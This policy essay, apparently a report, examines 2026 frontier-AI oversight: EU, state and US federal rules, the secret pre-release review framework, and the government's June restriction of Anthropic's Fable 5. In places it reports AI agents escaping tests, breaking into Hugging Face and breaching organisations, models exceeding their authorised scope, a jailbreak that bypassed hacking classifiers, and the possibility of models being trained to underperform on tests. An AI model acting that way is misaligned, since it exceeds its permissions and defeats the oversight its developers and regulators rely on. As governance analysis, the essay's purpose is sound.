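**Political favouritism.** Ball fears that both the AI industry and its opponents would pressure a licensing agency, and he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over such a basic technology. Vague rules make this worse. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written after the government restricted two companies' models in June 2026, he argues that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval, so officials had no standard to apply and would keep refusing it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also called the administration's actions a de facto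 licensing regime.

These complaints count more against secret, undefined approval than against approval under a published standard with a deadline and a right of appeal. Politics can also enter without a licensing law, because a government can use its general powers over exports and procurement to favour one developer over another. Neil Chilson, a critic of the June order whose comments appear in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, worried that the order's lack of deadlines would let officials pick winners and losers, but he conceded that the informal approach already in use might also be open to arbitrary treatment.

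**Competition with China.** Trump said in May that the draft order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A thirty-day wait would use up about a seventh of the average gap and a quarter of the smallest. That loss matters, but it would not by itself put China ahead, particularly as a developer can keep training its next model during the wait. An open-ended licence could use up far more of the lead.

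Sacks made a different argument about China that is harder to answer. He expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities within six months, whatever American companies did, and he wanted the government to concentrate on hardening American systems. A US licence can keep a foreign model off the US market, but it can't stop a criminal abroad from downloading it. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. Licensing American models can therefore give defenders a few months at best, and a strict licence could keep them from using those models in that time.

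A new approval system may seem unnecessary if the police can already prosecute attackers and victims can sue careless developers. Breaking into a computer is a crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but prosecution does little to deter a foreign intelligence service or a gang that its own government protects. Görgen also points to an imbalance in the withdrawn draft, which directed prosecutors at people who misuse AI while leaving compliance voluntary for the companies that build it.

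Lawsuits could make developers more careful, but only up to a point. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Calder is worth $2 billion and an attack using Heron does $10 billion of damage. Even if every victim wins in court, Calder can pay only a fifth of the loss, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful. Victims would also have to prove that the attack would not have succeeded without Heron and that Calder had been careless, which is difficult when the attacker has vanished and may have used several models. Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm and a court can trace it, and a large attack on infrastructure may not meet either condition.

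People can reject licences and still support rules. Ball himself thinks Mythos Preview made a hands-off policy unlikely to work. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for large AI developers as companies, rather than for particular models or their uses. Such a rule could require Calder to keep good security and honest test records all year without anyone having to approve Heron.

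### Can companies restrain themselves?

Developers have held back valuable products when no law required it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI would probably have released the model if it cared only about sales.

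The same companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had a reason, since a pause by one developer achieves little if a less careful rival takes its place. But developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so a promise that lapses then gives the public little protection.

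Anthropic was still willing to show restraint after dropping the pledge, since it restricted Mythos Preview only two months later. But without the pledge, the public had to rely on the company's judgement at the time. Hatheway objects to any arrangement in which safety depends on who the chief executive is.

Some developers also disagree about what restraint requires. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. If even one capable developer publishes its weights on that principle, the others' caution achieves only a delay. Voluntary restraint has probably prevented some harm in 2026, but it can't replace a rule that binds the least cautious developer.

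### What does a thirty-day wait cost?

AI companies replace their models so quickly that a month matters. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many test results into a single score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted 49 days. Thirty days is 61% of that time. Filings in Beijing take two months on average, which is longer than the median lead.

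The 61% figure assumes that only one developer has to wait. Suppose Heron could go on sale on 1 April and would be the best model available until a rival releases a better one 49 days later.

| Rule | Delay to Heron's sale | Heron's time in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | None | 49 days |
| Calder waits 30 days, its rival does not | 30 days | 19 days |
| Both wait 30 days | 30 days | 49 days |
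| Calder waits 60 days, its rival does not | 60 days | None |
| Calder's 30-day wait runs during partner testing | None | 49 days |

If both companies wait thirty days, Calder keeps its full lead. The delay mostly hurts customers, who get each new model a month later. A rule that covers Calder but not its rival does far more damage to competition, so developers have good reason to care which models a review covers.

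Time at the top of an index is also only a rough measure of commercial value, because companies keep selling models that have lost the lead, often to customers who care more about price or reliability. But seven weeks is a median, so about half of the leading models stayed on top for less time. A model that would have led for only four weeks would never lead if it alone had to wait thirty days.

Much of the wait can overlap with work that the developer would do anyway. If a thirty-day review of Heron began with partner testing on 1 March, it would finish before the paid service opened on 1 April, and Calder would lose no sales. The review and partner testing can't overlap if the government must have the model to itself first. Executive Order 14409 provides for official access before the partner stage. If Calder therefore delayed partner access by the full thirty days, the maker of the utilities'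 software would start its repairs a month later.

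## What does a notification duty achieve?

Under a notification duty, the developer still chooses the release date, so what a government gains depends on what the notice contains and how early it comes. With a few weeks' warning, officials can find testers, alert the utilities, and press Calder to give the maker of the remote-access software early access to the model. Over time, the notices also create a record of who is training powerful models, so if an unfamiliar model breaks into a hospital, investigators have a list of companies to call. The law can also require companies to answer follow-up questions truthfully, so officials don't have to rely on a company's goodwill.

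The government would need some other legal power to stop Heron. The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, such a power. The American state laws rely mainly on publicity and fines.

### The EU procedure, step by step

The EU's AI Act requires notice of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's online page for *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can change this figure without a new Act and describes it as under review.

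Suppose that in September, four months before Heron is finished, Calder reserves enough computers for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Calder knows in September that it will, so its notice is due by early October, about five months before trusted partners get the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the drafters' reason for requiring notice this early, which is that companies allocate computing power well in advance and can tell early that a model will meet the condition.

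With its notice, Calder may submit arguments that Heron, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Calder has to prove this, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the case must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and Heron stays in the class. If Calder never files, the Commission can designate Heron once it finds out, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class.

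Classification also requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Article 52 has no waiting period, so Calder doesn't need a reply before it releases Heron.

Early notice comes before the evaluations that produce the useful facts. The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, and in October nobody, including Calder, knows whether Heron will be able to attack a water company. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which also commits them to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, but that report comes much later, at around the time of release.

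### What the Commission has done with its powers

Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*), but a release goes ahead unless the office acts.

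The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but it sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data, which means that much of this first round had nothing to do with infrastructure.

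The AI Office faced harder cases when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July and when Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall view. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

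That is fairly damaging evidence against reporting duties, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But the reports also gave the Commission something to follow up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

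The Act's reach is also unclear. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to models still being tested, because it exempts research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the companies contest that reading and win, the Commission could know about a model months before its release and still have no power under the Act if the model escapes during a test.

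### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might need further legislation.

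The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply matters most, because it lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own published promises, though the company can still change them. A developer that dropped a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have to publish the new version of its framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

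The report that a large developer publishes on each new model must also state the model's intended uses and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can publish it at the same time as the model, in which case a water company gets no warning. Calder also could not safely name the flawed remote-access software in a public document, and the statute allows companies to redact details for security reasons. Officials could learn such details only from a confidential filing. California's confidential filings are quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and reports of "critical safety incidents", which are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

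New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for frameworks and model reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It adds a disclosure statement, which a large developer must file with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership. In its statement, Calder would disclose its ownership but nothing about Heron. A new office in the department can write further rules, so the state could require more information without passing another law.

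The definition of an incident limits what developers must report to New York. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists, among other things, a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A $50 million attack on a hospital network that injured nobody would probably fall outside all of these. The Hugging Face break-in might have fallen outside them too.

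Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins traces many of its core duties to California's and New York's laws, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois is also the first state to require an independent audit every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor can catch a company that misdescribes its own safety work, and neither California nor New York has a routine way to do that. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act and doesn't decide whether a particular model should be released. The company may also have replaced that model several times by the time the auditor arrives.

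| Law | Who must comply | What they file or publish | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notice that the model meets the condition; serious incident reports | Notice within two weeks of knowing | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Public framework and model reports; confidential risk summaries; incident reports | Model report by deployment; summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
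| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers, defined much as in California | Public framework and model reports; ownership statement; incident reports | Statement before developing, deploying or operating a model; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not filing the statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large developers, with revenue above $500 million | As in California, plus an annual independent audit | Model report before deployment; incidents within 72 hours; audits from 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |

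New York's penalties were originally ten times higher, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, so a developer in a close race might well pay it rather than reveal something embarrassing.

### The federal rule of 2023

For a little over a year, the United States had a national reporting duty that required more useful information than any of these state filings. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful models. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests, including how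 well a model could find software flaws and write attacks for them. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and gather information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. Supporters could point out that the government can't plan for a technology it knows nothing about. Critics replied that Congress had written the law to secure supplies, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. A president can quickly end a duty created by executive order, whereas SB 53 will last until California's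 legislature repeals it or federal law overrides it.

### Does anyone read the notices?

A notice that nobody reads still takes the developer work to prepare, and it may leave the public believing that officials are managing the risk. The agencies that receive these filings give some reason for worry. California and Illinois send theirs to emergency-management offices, which usually deal with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York chose a financial regulator, which at least has experience setting cybersecurity rules for banks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

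Even a careful reader of a notification has only the developer's account to rely on. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain and other groups made this complaint. They want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about computing power and test results. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

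The best reply to the objection is that reading notices takes much less staff time than testing models. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agency receives 40 notices a year and that each takes one official a day to read. A full examination of a model takes five people thirty working days, or 150 person-days. Examining all 40 models would take 6,000 person-days, more than twenty examiners could work in a year. Reading all the notices and examining only the four most worrying models would take 640, which they could manage.

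This works only if the notices let officials pick the right four. An EU notice that a model will pass 10^25 operations can't do that, because every model they are choosing among has passed the same threshold. New York's ownership statements don't help them choose either. Officials need test results for the particular danger, such as whether Heron can write working attacks on widely used software, before trusted partners get access. The 2023 order came closest to requiring this.

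Sorting by test results also favours a developer whose testing is inadequate. If Calder never tries Heron on remote-access software, its notice will look reassuring and officials will give it the lowest priority. The agency could guard against this by also examining two models chosen at random from those that looked harmless. With the same figures, this would bring the total to 940 person-days, still less than a sixth of the time needed to examine every model.

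## How does the US voluntary review work?

The US government can test some frontier models itself before release, instead of relying on the developer's written notice. This testing requires the developer's agreement. Executive Order 14409 was meant to turn these agreements into a regular procedure, but officials have not published most of the rules.

### Testing by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before deployment since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and several other leading developers signed up in May 2026. The first two agreements gave the government access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results.

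UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. Developers can give it deeper access than customers get, as when the institute tested GPT-6 Astra with the model's classifiers off.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release. If CAISI found that Heron could break into water companies, it could tell Calder, and Calder could repair the model, restrict it or sell it anyway. When UK AISI found that Astra would attack software outside the scope of a test, the finding did not legally require OpenAI to change anything. Voluntary testing suits a developer that wants to know about its model's problems, but it depends on the developer agreeing to more tests after an embarrassing result.

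### How 90 days became 30

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April pushed the White House to go further. Trump had begun his term promising to free AI from government constraints, but by early May his staff were preparing to become gatekeepers for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). They drafted an order asking developers to hand over models 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted closer to 14 days, though that figure comes from Pixelmind AI's summary of Axios' reporting.

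Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off. On 2 June he signed a version that asks for a review of up to 30 days. Developers had won a much shorter review than the leaked draft proposed, but the classified tests remained. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* found no major difference between the two versions apart from the length of the review.

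Section 3 of the order, which sets up the review, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. It never mentions CAISI, which had been testing models for two years, and the lead agencies need only consult its parent, the Commerce Department. They must also consult the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a role that CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* singles out as unusual. Days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy.

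### What Section 3 provides

Under Section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting CISA's director, the president's science adviser and others. Because the section concerns only hacking, it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so they need not explain much.

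Section 3(b) invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* misreads this as 30 days before public release. Calder plans to give Heron to its partners on 1 March, so officials could have it from 30 January, 61 days before it goes on sale. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, officials might first see Heron on 2 March, a day after the partners.

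The period can last at most 30 days and has no minimum, so Calder could offer a week. If officials found something alarming on the fifth day, Section 3 would not require Calder to wait for the results. It also contains no list of possible decisions and no procedure for extending the period. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so Calder could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept Heron for 45 days.

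The government also helps to choose the trusted partners, which may be the most valuable part of the arrangement for a water company. Calder might never think of inviting the firm that makes the utilities' remote-access software, but officials who had tested Heron would have a good reason to suggest it. In August, De Mooy reported that roughly 100 organisations had early access and found no published criteria for choosing them. In the same order, the White House directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

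Section 3(c) bars reading Section 3 as a licensing system. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a system by order anyway, unless an existing statute or a new one authorized it. But the clause limits only Section 3, and Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's models.

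### What is known about the secret framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, the detailed rules under which companies would take part. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials briefed invited companies on the finished version and told them the government would not publish it.

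The order makes the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework. The official seemed to accept this, telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whose sources were people briefed on the August meetings. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also described the exemption for open models. Later articles repeated the leaks with more certainty than the original reports.

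| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The government gets access up to 30 days before other trusted partners | The order |
| The tests of hacking ability are classified | The order |
| Open models are outside the framework | Leaks to Axios and to Dahlkamp and colleagues |
| Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Leak to Axios |
| Officials from several offices take part in each review | Leak to Axios |
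| "Employees" have limited access to a model during the review | Leak to Axios, which does not specify whose employees |
| Those employees work for the developer | Inference from Axios' wording |
| The framework itself is classified | A later retelling, which the official's remark contradicts |

The claim about employees could matter a great deal to developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cautiously took it to mean the company's own staff, and Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) then stated this as fact. It is at least as plausible that the limit applies to government employees who might copy or leak the model, because the order requires protection against "insider risk" when a developer gives the government access.

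If the restriction covers Calder's staff, they could lose up to a month of using Heron to write code or build its successor. That could hurt the company more than a later release date would. Keeping staff from using Heron would also reduce the danger of a model escaping or doing damage inside the company, which a rule about release dates does not address. If the restriction covers only officials, it is an ordinary security precaution.

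The exemption for open models has better support but is harder to justify. According to Axios, the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. But nobody can recall open weights, so an early review would be more useful for them than for a paid service.

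The review's limits are partly excusable because foreign developers have less reason to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that." But an American company could still submit a model before publishing its weights. The leaks also leave unclear how the review applies to Heron, since Calder plans to sell it as a closed model in April and publish the weights in June.

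Some open-weight companies would prefer to be included in the review. Fortune reports that they don't know whether they are allowed to submit a model, and that some fear customers will switch to closed-model rivals that look "government-approved".

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Test results are more reliable when a model is nearly finished, because further training can change what the model can do. But partners may get an earlier version, and the order puts the government's access before theirs. A company that followed the advice literally could give officials the model too late for them to influence who received it first.

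### Does the review have to be secret?

De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. She objects to leaving it to officials' discretion, and asks five questions about the framework:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
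- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

The order partly answers the second question by specifying a period of up to 30 days. But De Mooy argues that the government's handling of GPT-5.6 in June showed that nobody had defined when that period starts or on what grounds officials may extend it. She wants developers to receive written reasons and to be able to appeal to another authority. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

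Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and he accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But under the present rules, a company that lost out to a favoured rival might never learn why. When Conner published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in October, he still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI was still publishing tests of OpenAI's newest models in December, so the framework had evidently not ended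 the institute's access altogether.

Companies are also unlikely to join a voluntary scheme they can't read about. Firms that missed the August briefing might stay out for this reason, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Large companies that have seen the rules can plan their releases around them, while smaller competitors have to guess what the rules are.

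There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its test problems, they could end up in developers' training data, and a high score would then be weak evidence of a model's ability. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench. A developer could also try to avoid a review by training its model to fail the published problems without making it any less dangerous. And a test of whether a model can break into real systems may contain working methods for doing so, possibly including some that the NSA uses. Experts at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, counted the classified benchmarks among the order's important steps.

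Keeping tests secret can also hide their faults. UK AISI disclosed the router fault in Zero Energy, so readers could allow for it. If a similar fault in a classified test caused a model to cross the threshold, the developer might never learn of the fault.

The arguments for secret tests don't justify hiding the deadline, the appeal route or the criteria for choosing partners. De Mooy proposes separating public from secret information the way export controls have for decades. Under those controls, the government publishes a threshold, such as an encryption key length in bits, so that companies can work out their obligations, and keeps its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of ability that bring a model into review, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, and keep the test problems secret. Calder could then tell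 from its own tests in January that Heron was likely to be covered, and plan for the review.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a model's measured skill depends on who tests it and how hard they try, while a key's length is the same whoever measures it. Calder's engineers might get Heron to write a working attack in two attempts out of ten, and the NSA's specialists in seven. Public criteria would therefore help developers predict whether their models were covered, but less reliably for models near the threshold. Developers of those models could ask the NSA for a ruling, which the order already allows. Some might train their models to do worse in the published categories. If a model really became less capable of attacks, the public would be safer, and if it only appeared to, the secret tests might reveal that.

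### From August to December

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. The best available list of participants predates the framework. In June, thezvi relayed in *The Once And Future Fable #4* a New York Times report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to voluntary review and that the administration was pressing Meta to join. Participation under such pressure is still legally voluntary, but a company may not feel free to leave.

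At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, which relies on companies to check themselves. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz), the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal teams, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It might still catch problems that a 30-day review would miss, since internal teams and auditors can watch a company throughout the year. It is not clear whether the auditors will be able to publish their findings.

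On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose stated job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult critical infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Bessent's department helps to lead the work under the June order, so the force could influence the reviews, but the government has not explained how the force relates to them.

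Clayton's force met the companies in early December. The companies agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and the White House expects the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. That committee will assess whether the companies are keeping to the accord, so evidence about how well it works will not be available for some time.

In October NIST, the NSA and CISA also published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks out of its limits during training or testing. The agencies advise developers to assume that AI agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. CAISI apparently took part under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

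By early December the government had published no list of models that it had designated, reviewed or cleared under the framework. The closest thing to a result was a joint statement on 2 December from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. American developers had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and the agencies had assessed them with the companies. The agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, but did not identify the affected systems. They did not attribute the information sharing to the framework, and the companies might have reported the discoveries without it.

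Some members of Congress no longer wanted to rely on voluntary cooperation. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to their models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

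## What happened when Washington intervened in June 2026?

In June 2026, before officials had finished the rules for voluntary review, the Trump administration twice restricted who could use a new American model. It ordered Anthropic, three days after a launch, to cut off foreign users, and it asked OpenAI to limit an upcoming launch.

### Anthropic, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same model. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

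Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also relays a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. By that account, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

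On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

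The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, and that export controls were a last resort. In this account, Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but gave no details of the threat.

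The 90-minute figure therefore comes from Anthropic's side and refers to a deadline given in a phone call, though Mondaq and others later attributed it to the written order. That deadline would have passed at about 2.30 p.m. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

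Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. David Sacks called the jailbreak serious and said it made a cyber weapon operable.

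The public evidence favours Anthropic on this particular jailbreak, although most of it comes from Anthropic and the government has not published the NSA's assessment. But officials had to decide within a day, and one bypass could have been a sign of others. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for organisations on an approved list, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

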